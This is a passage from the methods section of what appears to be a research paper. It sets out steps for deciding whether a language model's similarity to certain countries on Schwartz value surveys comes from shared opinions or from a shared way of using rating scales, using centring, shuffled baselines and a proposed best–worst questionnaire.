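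4. Put all the scales on a common range with the formula that Fischer and Milfont give, 100 × (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option), after making the high number stand for "agree" or "like me" throughout.
5. Correct the 21 portraits person by person, first by centring and then by standardisation, before averaging within countries. On the other questions, record only which side of the middle each person chose. Do the same for the model.
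6. Rank the 30 countries by their correlation with the model on the uncorrected, centred and standardised portraits, and by agreement in direction on the other questions. Also rank them on the uncorrected answers with the measure that Wightman and colleagues used. Draw new samples of people and questions many times to see how uncertain each rank is.
7. Shuffle the model's answers among the portraits, and rank the countries by average squared distance from a thousand such copies.

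If nobody skipped a question, the centred and uncorrected portraits should give the same correlations with national averages, so step 6 is a useful check on the calculations. Centring can still change the distances.

A shuffled copy has the model's response style but none of its opinions, since it gives the same set of ratings to the wrong portraits. It is a better baseline than the midpoint model for models that use the endpoints. It also avoids a problem with the portraits, whose scale has more options on the "like me" side, so that its centre isn't neutral. If x̄ and ȳ are the average answers of the model and a country, and s and t their spreads, the average squared distance of the copies from the country is

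(x̄ − ȳ)² + s² + t²

The real model's distance is smaller than the copies' average by 2str, where r is the model's correlation with the country. In the four-question example, the copies are on average 2.81 from country E and 0.41 from country M. The model is 1.21 from E, so its opinions bring it 1.60 closer. Its distance from M is 0.41, the same as the copies' average, so its use of the scale accounts for all of that distance. For a given positive correlation, the reduction is larger for countries with a larger spread, t. Dividing the reduction by 2st leaves the correlation.

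An eighth step would require new human data. A few hundred people in each of several countries, including some countries with similar opinions but different response styles, could answer a best–worst questionnaire about Schwartz's values. The model would answer it too, with the options in every order. If the model is closest to the same countries on this task as on the ratings, a similar way of using rating scales can't be the reason it is close to them.

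The researcher should choose the main correction before seeing any rankings, because different corrections may favour different countries. The correlation between the old and new rankings is also too blunt a test on its own. In the work of Liu and colleagues it never fell below 0.88, although some countries moved more than ten places. Changes among countries with similar opinions are more informative. The four views predict different results:

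| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Models share nations' values | The same countries stay closest after correction and on the best–worst task, and the shuffled copies rank countries differently from the real model. |
| Models share nations' use of the scale | The shuffled copies produce much the same ranking as the model's uncorrected answers. After correction, countries with a similar response style fall and others replace them. |
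| Response style is part of culture | Correction lowers the countries whose style the model shares, but the model also expresses itself as people there do in ordinary conversation. |
| Survey answers reveal neither | Reversing the options or rewording the prompt changes the ranking as much as any correction does, and the 200 pairs of statements show no consistent style. |
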